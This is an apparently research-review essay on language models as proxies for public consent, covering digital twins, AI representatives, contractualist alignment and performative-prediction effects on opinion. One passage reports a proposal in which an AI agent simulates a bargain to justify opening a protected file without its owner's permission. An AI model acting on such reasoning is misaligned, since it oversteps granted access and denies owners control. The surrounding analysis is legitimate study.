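# Opinion drift and feedback effects in language-model proxies of public consent

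## How a language model comes to stand in for public consent

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text records what people think, so researchers can also use the model to predict how someone would answer a question about immigration or the minimum wage. A simulated public is a set of these answers meant to show what a population would say. Simulated surveys appeal to pollsters partly because they save the time of finding people willing to answer.

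These predictions have another use in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values and interests. An AI system whose decisions affect many people cannot ask all of them every time, but it could rely on a model's prediction that they would accept a given rule or statement. A prediction used in place of asking them is called a consent proxy.

A consent proxy can be accurate at first and become inaccurate later. People may change their minds after the model's training data ends. The prediction may also change what people think if they read it or live under a rule based on it.

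### Making a model answer as somebody else

The cheapest method is to describe a person in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. The description might read "male, aged 50 to 59, West Midlands, white, Labour voter, no religion." The survey question follows, and the model produces an answer that fits the description. The model itself does not change. To simulate a population, a researcher repeats this with many descriptions, representing each group in the same proportion as in the real population.

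People who match on age, region and party still disagree with each other, however, and the model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a simple way to picture this. They assume that the preference a model attributes to a person is, on average,

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the person's true preference, μ is the model's prior idea of what people in general prefer, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose support for a policy runs from 0 to 100, the person stands at 20 and the model's prior is 60. With λ at 0.5, the model puts the person at 40. Chen and colleagues also assume that complete disclosure would be infinitely costly, so nobody in their model ever gets a perfect representative. The formula is an assumption and not a measurement, but it shows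 why a richer profile ought to help.

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from the profile of one real person. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) details how the American polling organisation built twins for several thousand members of its survey panel. Each profile began with facts such as income, county, religious attendance and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024. The researchers added 71 variables from a survey the person had taken in 2025, on topics ranging from trust in other people to Social Security cuts. GPT-5.1 then wrote a short "expert reflection" on each person, in the voice of a social scientist, to bring out what the profile implied but did not state. Claude Opus 4.6 received the profile and the reflection and answered the survey one question at a time. Its earlier answers were added to the prompt to keep later answers consistent.

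Pew Research Center could have asked the model what percentage of Americans hold each view, and it acknowledges that such aggregate estimates are generally more accurate. But researchers can't break a single percentage down by age or party afterwards, and separately generated percentages may not be consistent with each other.

Reported accuracy varies considerably. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. That figure is a ratio, not the share of answers the twins got right. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions.

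Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A developer continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, in this case statements that real people have written, so that it becomes more likely to produce text like theirs.

All of these methods use a model with a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Later events can affect the model's answers only if a developer trains it again, somebody puts information about them in the prompt, or somebody connects the model to a source of news. Profiles can also become outdated. Pew's twins answered questions from 2026 partly using what their human counterparts had said in 2025, so even a new model could have relied on views that some of those people no longer held.

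### Speaking for absent participants

A poll forecast can begin to stand in for public consent when people use it to decide what a rule should say. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a small teaching tool that does this. They interviewed 90 people about two policies, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and had GPT-4.1 read each transcript and predict that person's support for any policy text. The predictions matched the interviewees' own votes 82% of the time. Then 44 students rewrote the policies to win as much predicted support as they could, with a $50 bonus for the most successful. Average predicted support rose from around 50% to between 70% and 75%.

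But Ravi and colleagues had checked the predictions only against votes on the two original policies, not on the students' versions. Students who saw only the numbers, without the reasons behind them, reached the same level of support with statements that scored lower for quality. One of them described adding words to obscure the statement's meaning. Agora is an educational exercise, and its designers do not offer it as a substitute for public consultation, but it shows how easily a prediction of opinion becomes a target.

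*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to actual representation by training language models to write critiques in a participant's place. The data came from groups of three to five people in the UK. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, and a mediator model, the Habermas Machine, drafted a consensus statement for the group to endorse. Every participant then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

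They had 1,662 of these episodes, from 2,290 people, and kept 330 back to test the models on people and questions not used in training. One model had 1 billion parameters and the other 30 billion. Each received the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft statement, and what the participant had written about other questions.

Jarrett and colleagues judge how faithfully a model represents a person by its effect on the group's outcome. They compare the statement a group would arrive at with its real members to the one it would arrive at with representatives in their place, and score both by how much each member would value them. The smaller the gap between the expected scores, the better the representation. Formally, they take the largest gap over all the decision procedures and scoring functions under consideration. They think it is wrong to test instead whether the model writes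 exactly what the person would have written, with exactly the same probabilities. That test demands too much, because a representative need not reproduce somebody's spelling or tone, and too little, because small mistakes can compound as participants and mediator respond to one another.

Jarrett and colleagues used rougher measures in their experiment. They checked how much probability each model assigned to the real participant's critique, and had a much larger model compare the generated critiques with the human ones. To measure outcomes, they had the mediator revise its draft in response to the generated critiques, then used another model to predict how much each participant would agree with the revised draft.

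Fine-tuning and larger size both improved the models' critiques. Predicted agreement with the final statement dropped significantly when untuned models wrote the critiques, but little or not at all when fine-tuned models did. For a participant who supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad, the small fine-tuned model blandly endorsed the draft, while the large one kept the warning. Small models given only a person's demographics along with the opinion and the draft did much worse than those given the person's statements on other questions instead. Adding demographics to those statements made almost no difference.

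I̶t̶ is easy to read too much into this.

The agreement scores came from a model rather than the participants, and Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation. Replacing one participant at a time is also an easy test, because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. A bigger limit is that every representative worked from an opinion the participant had just written on the exact question under debate, and stood in for that participant at only one step, so the experiment cannot show how well a representative would do a year later. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating and improving decision procedures, and say they do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

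### Approximating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, would give simulated agreement a more direct role in what AI systems do. They start from contractualism, a family of moral theories that say the right rules are those that people with different values would agree to under suitable conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and bargain over it. Since that is rarely possible, Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system choose among approximations that require different amounts of resources. Real people can bargain, as in a citizens' assembly. The system can also simulate the bargain with a model of each person's interests, or apply a stored rule from earlier bargaining.

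In one formal version of the proposal, the benefit of an arrangement is the product of everyone's gains compared with no cooperation:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

An arrangement that leaves even one of the N people no better off therefore scores zero. The system should choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the resources it uses, including computing and the effort of consulting people. Simulating a bargain is worthwhile when the information it adds is worth more than the resources it uses.

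In one example from Levine and colleagues, an AI agent needs a protected file on a shared drive, but nobody can reach the research collaborator who owns it. A simple rule forbids opening the file without permission. Simulating a bargain might lead the agent to conclude that the owner would waive the rule, because the owner gains too. They tested four models on 240 cases involving AI agents. In half of the cases, breaking a rule did minor harm and benefited everyone, and in the other half, the rule and the bargain led to the same decision. Models instructed to follow rules did well only where the two agreed. Models instructed to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right but produced the longest outputs. When the prompt let models choose their method, output length fell between the other two.

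The bargaining instructions include the question "What would each person consent to if they were actually consulted?", so the model's answer is a very direct proxy for consent. But Levine and colleagues consulted nobody in the experiment. They assigned the correct answers themselves, based on mutual benefit. High accuracy therefore shows that the models can follow the theory's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether they can forecast what people would say. The instructions also tell the model to imagine bargainers with perfect information and unlimited time, who might accept things that busy, half-informed people would refuse. There is a separate dispute about whether a predicted agreement binds anyone.

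Levine and colleagues count it as a virtue of their approach that a system can revisit a rule when circumstances or interests shift, either simulating the agreement again or asking people for more input, and then write a new rule. Asking people is the better way to catch a change of mind, because a model that repeats the simulation with the same training data and no new information about them will probably give much the same answer.

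### Initial error, drift and performative effect

Suppose a model's training data come from a time when 60% of people in each of two towns, Town A and Town B, accept a rule. Two years later, the model still predicts 60% for both, but events in Town A have reduced acceptance there to 50%. The model's prediction for Town A is now 10 points too high because of opinion drift, which is any change in a population's views after the period the model's data describe, whatever its cause.

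The same events happened in Town B and would have lowered acceptance by the same amount, but the council there had published the model's report that 60% of residents accept the rule. Some people took this as a sign that the rule was reasonable, and acceptance stayed at 60%. A survey would match the model's figure exactly, but only because publishing the figure had affected opinion. The performative effect is the part of a change in opinion that comes from publishing or acting on the model's output. In Town B, it raised acceptance by 10 points, which cancelled the fall that events alone would have caused. An official who took the survey as proof that the model keeps up with opinion might then trust it on another rule, where no published report had kept acceptance steady.

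In Town C, 50% accepted the rule when the training data were collected, and 50% accept it now, so the model's figure of 60% was wrong from the start. Researchers with only a single later survey could not distinguish this initial error from the drift in Town A.

| Town | Acceptance at cutoff | Acceptance two years later | Acceptance two years later without the model's report | Model's prediction | Model's error two years later |
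|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

The later error equals the initial error minus the drift, and the drift is the performative effect plus the change from all other causes. A survey from around the cutoff would distinguish Town A from Town C. The figure in the fourth column describes something that did not happen, so no survey of Town B can supply it.

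Initial error can be very large. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated respondents thought that China benefits more than the United States from their trade, 56 points above the real share. Opinion seldom moves that far in a year or two, so most of the gap was probably there from the start. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), the average error on the more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before was 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed over the life of each question. If drift were the main problem, one might expect bigger errors where opinion had moved more. The comparison is rough because it counts movement before the cutoff as well as after it. Determining how much of a 12-point error is due to the passage of time would require a baseline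 from around the cutoff.

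## Theory: what happens when a prediction changes the opinion it predicts

In Town B, the council published a figure of 60%, and acceptance of the rule stayed at 60% because of it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described a similar problem in 1928. He argued that nobody could forecast the economy using only economic theory and statistics, because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it predicts. Astronomers can publish the date of an eclipse without changing it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Morgenstern's reasoning and surveys research on the problem.

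A prediction can be self-fulfilling, making the predicted outcome more likely, or self-negating, making it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so the staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. Published opinion figures can also have either effect, since some people join a majority when they hear of one and others react against it.

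### A forecast that stays true after publication

Two papers from 1954 replied to Morgenstern's argument. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with voters, who may move towards the candidate a forecast puts ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices. They distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing because nobody hears them, from public predictions, which can change events, and asked when a public prediction would still come true.

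Suppose 54% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% wins the candidate another 0.4 points. A pollster who publishes 54% will be wrong, because publication raises support to 55.6%. Publishing 55.6% would also be wrong, because it raises support to 56.2%. But a pollster who publishes 56.7% will be right, because that forecast produces support of 56.7%. If voters favour the underdog instead, so that each point above 50% loses the candidate 0.4 points, the forecast that comes true is 52.9%.

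The general argument needs only a curve. Write ŷ for the forecast and R(ŷ) for the support that results from publishing it, both as shares between 0 and 1. A forecast comes true if

R(ŷ) = ŷ

A square graph of R has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting support up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at least once. Any point where they touch is a forecast that stays true after publication, called a fixed point. With several quantities, the argument relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

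The argument assumes that R is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in support. With a jump, the curve can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. The argument also assumes that only the forecast varies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses a very narrow class of data.

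Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people would respond to figures nobody has published yet. There may also be more than one correct forecast. If people mostly follow what they believe the majority thinks, forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% can all be correct. Opinion will then match whichever of these figures the pollster publishes, so the forecast's accuracy doesn't show what people would have thought without it.

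### The population as a function of the model

A consent proxy makes many predictions, one for each person or group, and its developers can retrain it on the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed population, and training searches for the θ that fits the data best. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model in use, so they write it as D(θ), the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ.

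For a consent proxy, the characteristics might be age and region, and the outcome is whether the person accepts the rule. Let Z stand for one person's characteristics and outcome, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's prediction for that person gets worse. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the population that it has itself affected:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

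A model is performatively stable if, once the population has responded to it, no other model would fit that population better. Retraining a stable model on new data would therefore produce the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model scored on the population it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to two groups of people. Suppose 60% of city residents and 40% of country residents would accept a rule if predictions had no influence. Suppose also that for every point the model's prediction for a group is above or below 50%, the group's actual acceptance moves a fifth of a point in the same direction.

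| Model | Predicted acceptance, city and country | Actual acceptance, city and country |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no influence | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| Stable model | 62.5% and 37.5% | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Optimal model | 66.7% and 33.3% | 63.3% and 36.7% |

The stable model is exactly right about both groups, but it widens the gap between them from 20 points to 25. The optimal model is wrong by more than 3 points in each group, yet its average squared error on individuals is slightly lower. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes each one closer to unanimity and makes its members easier to predict.

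Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two routes to a low risk. Let φ be the model currently in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's average loss on the population as it is today, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The term in brackets is the change in loss from changing the population, and reducing it is called steering. A developer who looks only at the total can't tell whether a model has learned what people think or has made them easier to predict.

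Forecasters often use "proper" scoring rules, under which an expert gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. That guarantee assumes the report can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that when it can, the report with the best expected score generally differs from the expert's beliefs. If developers reward a consent proxy for accuracy after its predictions are public, they may be rewarding it for publishing something other than its best estimate.

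### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the simplest version, they deploy a model, collect data from the population that responds to it, fit a new model to those data and deploy that one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process reaches a stable model. Their condition is

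ε < γ/β

ε is the population's sensitivity to the model. The populations that two models produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of soil.

The other two symbols describe the loss. Training follows the slope of the loss downhill, and β limits how fast that slope can change as the parameters or the data change. The symbol γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, a property called strong convexity. The larger γ is, the less a change in the data shifts that lowest point.

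When the condition holds, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.2, three rounds of retraining remove more than 99% of the original distance. Retraining on finite samples, such as surveys, gets close to the stable model with high probability if the samples are large enough, but this guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β).

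Perdomo and colleagues also proved that each assumption is necessary. If the population is too sensitive, or the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex, retraining may never settle. For example, a public might unanimously reject a rule whenever the model predicts at least 50% support, and unanimously accept it otherwise. If the model predicts full support, the rule gets none. Retrained on that result, the model predicts no support, the rule gets full support, and the cycle repeats forever. The smallest possible error is 50 points, which comes from predicting 50%.

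The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues ran their tests in a simulation that used real credit data, but they specified in advance how borrowers would react. Nobody can calculate ε for a real public without observing how that public responds to different models.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie near each other if the population is not very sensitive and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and develops methods that reduce performative risk directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to check than stability. A developer can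 confirm that a model is stable using data only from the population it has produced, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how the population would have responded to every other model.

### Why stability says nothing about unaided opinion

Both tests compare a model with a population that has already responded to some model, not with what people would have thought if nobody had deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, because the data collected after deployment never contradict the model. In the example of the two groups, a survey would match the stable model's figures of 62.5% and 37.5% exactly and would not reveal the figures of 60% and 40%.

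The mathematics also leaves out unaided opinion. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) notes that the original framework has no case for a world without a deployed model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. The function D takes a model as its input and returns a population. To ask what people would think unaided, researchers have to add "no model" to the possible inputs and find out what D returns for it.

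*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) revisits the question of 1954 with calibrated forecasts as the goal. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people given a 60% chance of accepting a rule do accept it. Multicalibration is stricter and requires this within many groups as well as overall. Perdomo proves that a developer can always find such forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them.

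Perdomo's proof doesn't require the outcome to change continuously with the prediction. This matters because institutions often act on thresholds. A school might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level, and the outcome then jumps at that level. Perdomo handles such jumps by randomizing the forecast. He starts with an existing type of algorithm that makes predictions in sequence and keeps its average error low even if an opponent chooses each outcome to make it wrong, so the guarantee also holds for a real public. The algorithm produces a slightly different prediction rule in each round, and the final forecaster picks one of those rules at random for each prediction. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

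He then gives an example that shows how little this can mean. People behave almost exactly as forecast, but if the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance is 1 point higher, and if it is above 50%, the true chance is 1 point lower. No single forecast is therefore correct. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average, since the true chances are 51% and just over 49%. These forecasts pass every calibration test that doesn't depend on separating forecasts of 50% from those just above it.

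They are also about as uninformative as a forecast can be. Each person's decision remains close to a coin toss, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any fixed prediction could produce in this population. If the forecaster had announced 0%, only 1% would have accepted, and the error would have been 0.01. Announcing 100% would have produced the same error. Perdomo takes this to show that predicting well in a social setting sometimes requires steering the outcome.

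That remedy does little for a consent proxy. Calibration leaves the public evenly divided, and accuracy is highest when the forecast moves nearly everyone to yes or nearly everyone to no. The people in the example have no opinion apart from the forecast, so it makes no sense to ask which answer is faithful to them. Real people usually do have an independent opinion, which neither calibration nor accuracy measures.

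Perdomo's result also fits a consent proxy better when it predicts individuals' opinions than when it produces one figure for a whole town. In his setting, each person's outcome depends on the prediction made about that person, so a forecaster can give different people slightly different numbers. A council that publishes a single figure can't do this. It could choose the figure at random each time it publishes, but then its figures would be right only on average over many publications.

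### What survives repeated retraining

Suppose opinion does have a part that the model can't affect. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what becomes of it when a model is trained again and again on data it has influenced. Write s for the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, m for the model's prediction and a for the strength of its influence. The outcome is then

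s + am

Each retrained model predicts the outcome that its predecessor produced. If a lies between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at

s/(1 − a)

At a = 1 there is no stable point, because every round adds s again. Hardt's new result covers influence at least this strong. If the developer penalises large predictions, a common technique called regularisation, retraining converges even when the model's influence far exceeds the stable signal. The final prediction is proportional to s, whatever the first model predicted. These results concern a model's predictions, so they don't require the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters.

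Hardt states explicitly that this feedback preserves the ranking of options but not their absolute levels of support. That is reassuring if a developer only needs a ranking. Suppose the stable parts of support for two rules are 30 points and 20 points. If the model's influence is 0.2, support settles at 37.5% and 25%. If it is 0.5, support settles at 60% and 40%. The same rule leads both times, but it has a majority only when the influence is stronger. This matters because consent usually depends on the level of support as well as the order.

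The ranking can also fail if the model has more influence on some subjects than on others. If its influence is 0.2 for the first rule and 0.6 for the second, they settle at 37.5% and 50%, in the opposite order. This could easily happen with public opinion, since a published figure probably sways people more on an obscure rule than on a familiar one.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of the training text in each round comes from a stable human source, the model moves towards that source, however small the share. With 20% fresh human text, the gap shrinks by a fifth each round. But the source has to be independent of the model. If people have read the model's report on what their town thinks, the text they write afterwards is still human but no longer a stable source.

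### One town, with and without memory

To combine these results in one example, let unaided support for a rule be b = 50% and a model's estimate of it be m = 60%. The council publishes the model's figure in regular rounds, and each publication has an influence of a = 0.2, a value chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the persuasion experiments. An influence of 0.2 could mean that everybody moves a fifth of the way towards the figure, or that a fifth of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it.

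Suppose first that people have no memory of earlier rounds. Each time, they start from their own unaided opinion and move towards the published figure:

p = (1 − a)b + am = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%

The model's error has fallen from 10 points to 8 without retraining or new information, entirely because support rose by 2 points. Support stays at 52% as long as the council keeps publishing 60%, and returns to 50% if it stops. An underdog effect of the same strength (a = −0.2) would lower support to 48% and raise the error to 12 points.

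Now suppose that people do have memory, in the sense that they start each round from wherever the last one left them:

p(t + 1) = (1 − a)p(t) + am

The first publication raises support to 52%, as before, and the second raises it to 53.6%. The gap between the model's figure and actual support shrinks by a fifth every round. After ten rounds it is about 1 point, with support at 58.9%. A survey at that stage would make the model look very accurate, although its figure was 10 points too high when the council first published it and the model has not changed since. If the council then stops publishing, support stays at 58.9%.

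Retraining can remove the influence or make it permanent, depending on memory. Suppose the developers survey the town after each round and fit the model perfectly to the result. Without memory, the model's figure falls from 60% to 52%, then to 50.4%, and soon settles at 50%. This is Hardt's formula with s = (1 − a)b, and the stable point equals unaided opinion because people average the model's figure with their own view. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.2, well below the γ/β of 1, so the condition for convergence holds.

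With memory, perfect retraining stops further drift but does not undo the shift in opinion that the original mistake caused. After the first publication, support is 52%. The retrained model correctly reports 52%, which matches the town's current opinion, so support stays there. If the developers wait ten rounds before they retrain, support stays at 58.9% instead. Every level of support is stable under perfect retraining, and the town's final level depends on how long the original mistake went uncorrected.

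Retraining is rarely perfect. A model might still overstate support by 5 points after every retraining, perhaps because people who answer surveys are more favourable than those who don't. In the table, this retrained model's prediction starts at 55% and the frozen model's at 60%, while actual support starts at 50% in every case.

| Round | Frozen model, no memory | Frozen model, memory | Retrained model, no memory | Retrained model, memory |
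|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 52% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 52% |
| 5 | 52% | 56.7% | 51.25% | 55% |
| 10 | 52% | 58.9% | 51.25% | 60% |

Without memory, the bias has little effect, and support settles at 51.25%. With memory, support rises by 1 point a round for as long as the bias lasts. The retrained model eventually moves opinion further than the frozen one, because a frozen model can pull opinion only as far as its own figure, while a biased retrained model always reports a figure slightly above current support. If skewed surveys cause the bias, each new survey overstates true support by 5 points, so the model appears to be 1 point too low when it is 4 points too high. Neither error grows from round to round, so the model's measured accuracy does not reveal that support is rising. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, people and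 a language model also learn repeatedly from each other.

The original framework of performative prediction is the version without memory. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at different times produces the same population, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the environment as reacting to each model as if it were the first. They also discuss "stateful" variants, in which the population's response depends on its past.

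Whether real opinion has memory in this sense probably depends on the subject. The version without memory suits people who keep encountering their own reasons for a view. For example, a driver who pays a congestion charge every morning will notice the cost whatever the council says the town thinks. In the version with memory, b drops out of the equation after the first round. This suits unfamiliar questions, such as what an AI agent may do with a shared file, where people may have no earlier view to return to.

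Most opinion probably lies between these extremes. Suppose people keep most of their current view in each round but also move a fraction r of the way back towards their unaided one:

p(t + 1) = (1 − a − r)p(t) + am + rb

Setting r to 0 gives full memory, and setting it to 1 − a gives none. The model that always overstates support by 5 points then leads to a final level of

b + 5a/r

With r at 0.8, this is the 51.25% in the table. It rises to 60% with r at 0.1 and to 70% with r at 0.05. The model's bias and influence are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends heavily on how strongly people's own experience pulls them back.

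The example leaves out drift in unaided opinion, which can make the results of retraining hard to interpret in practice. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to work out the strength of influence, a, if nothing else is changing. In the version without memory, perfect retraining gives figures of 60%, 52% and 50.4%. These fall by 8 points and then by 1.6, and the ratio of the two falls is 0.2, which equals a. But if events lower unaided support to 48% before the last figure, that figure becomes 48.8%, the ratio is 0.4, and the model seems to have twice the influence it really has.

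Influence may also fade with repetition. The formula with memory treats the tenth announcement of 60% as just as persuasive as the first, which is hard to believe. If each announcement is less persuasive than the one before, support could stop changing well before it reaches 58.9%.

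## Comparisons with surveys taken after the training cutoff

The examples so far used invented numbers. To measure real errors, researchers compare a model's answers with a sample of people's answers to the same questions, using a survey taken after the model's training cutoff. The training data may contain the results of an older survey, which the model could repeat without being any good at prediction.

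### Digital twins against three surveys from 2026

Pew Research Center tested its digital twins in this way on three surveys of its own panel, from January, March and April 2026. Each panellist in the comparison had one twin, for a total of 6,700 twins in January, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April. Pew left out about 1,800 other January respondents because running Claude Opus 4.6 for all of them would have cost too much. Each twin received the questions in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if that person had answered in Spanish.

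Pew started the March and April replications the day after the human surveys closed, to leave little time for intervening events. It had tested its methods on the January survey, which Opus answered several weeks late. The delay probably made little difference, since the model's training had already ended.

The twins' average error was 12 points, but Pew Research Center found them especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This table shows the inaccuracy for Republicans on approval of President Trump. Each party includes people who only lean towards it.

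| Share approving of Trump | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, February 2025 | 47% | 10% | 84% |
| People, April 2025 | 40% | 7% | 75% |
| People, June 2025 | 41% | 7% | 80% |
| People, August 2025 | 38% | 6% | 74% |
| People, autumn 2025 | 40% | 6% | 78% |
| People, January 2026 | 37% | 6% | 72% |
| People, April 2026 | 34% | 5% | 69% |
| Twins, January 2026 survey | 46% | 7% | 88% |
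| Twins, April 2026 survey | 46% | 8% | 88% |

Human approval fell from 37% to 34% between the two surveys that Pew replicated, while the twins' figure stayed at 46%. For Democrats, the twins were within 3 points of the human result both times. Nearly all of the error was among Republicans, whose approval the twins overstated by 16 points in January and 19 points in April.

Pew Research Center also picked out questions on recent events. In the winter of 2025–26, federal immigration officers in the United States wore masks during large enforcement operations, and people argued over whether they should. On 28 February 2026, a war began between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other.

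| Question | All: people / twins | Democrats: people / twins | Republicans: people / twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% / 17% | 11% / 1% | 67% / 35% |
| Acceptable for people to film immigration officers | 74% / 86% | 88% / 99% | 60% / 72% |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 36% / 48% | 9% / 9% | 67% / 93% |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 41% / 51% | 19% / 10% | 65% / 94% |
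| War will leave the Iranian people worse off | 36% / 55% | 56% / 94% | 17% / 13% |

The twins overstated Republican support for the strikes by 26 points but understated Republican acceptance of masks by 32, so their errors did not always favour the government. On the last question, they were nearly right about Republicans but off by 38 points for Democrats.

The twins were wrong in a different way about how much Americans had heard about data centres. Of the twins, 94% answered "a little", compared with 49% of people. Only 3% of twins had heard a lot, compared with a quarter of people, and 3% had heard nothing, compared with 26%.

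### How much of the error is staleness

The model may have been out of date, since its figure of 46% for Trump's approval is close to the 47% that Pew measured among real people in February 2025, at the start of his second term. Pew says only that failures on recent events are especially common, though not universal, when the events came after the model's cutoff.

Simple recall of February 2025 does not explain the twins' results by party. At that time, 84% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats approved, a gap of 74 points. The twins' gap in January was 81 points, wider than in any of the seven human surveys. The totals are similar because the twins were too favourable for one party and slightly too unfavourable for the other.

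How much of the Republican error counts as drift depends on the starting date. If the model's information about Republicans came from February 2025, and it would have given 88% then too, its estimate started 4 points too high, and the fall in real approval to 72% accounts for the other 12 points of its error in January 2026. If its information came from April 2025, when 75% of Republicans approved, the estimate started 13 points too high and drift accounts for only 3. No starting date in the table makes 88% correct. Only the last 3 points of error, which appeared between January and April 2026 while the twins' figure stayed the same, are clearly due to a change in real approval.

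Part of the error may come from the profiles, which record how each person voted in 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), 84% of people who had voted for Trump approved of him in January 2026, compared with 99% of their twins. The model apparently treated the vote as near-certain evidence of approval. The connection between a person's 2024 vote and their present opinion can change over time, even though the record of the vote stays accurate.

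Staleness explains the data-centre answers even less well. A model with old information about a subject that has since become more prominent should produce too many twins who have never heard of it. Instead, far too few twins said they had never heard of data centres, and too few said they had heard a lot. Too many chose the middle answer, as they did on many subjects unrelated to the news. For example, Pew Research Center found that 40% of Americans thought "keeps his promises" described Trump not at all well, but only 3% of twins chose that answer.

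The training cutoff is also unlikely to explain why the model so rarely expresses uncertainty. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that on opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4% of the time. The twins also overstated people's factual knowledge, with 98% correctly picking freedom of the press as a First Amendment right, compared with 52% of people. The shortage of "not sure" answers matters for a consent proxy because many people affected by a new rule will have no view on it, and the model will count some of them as supporters and others as opponents.

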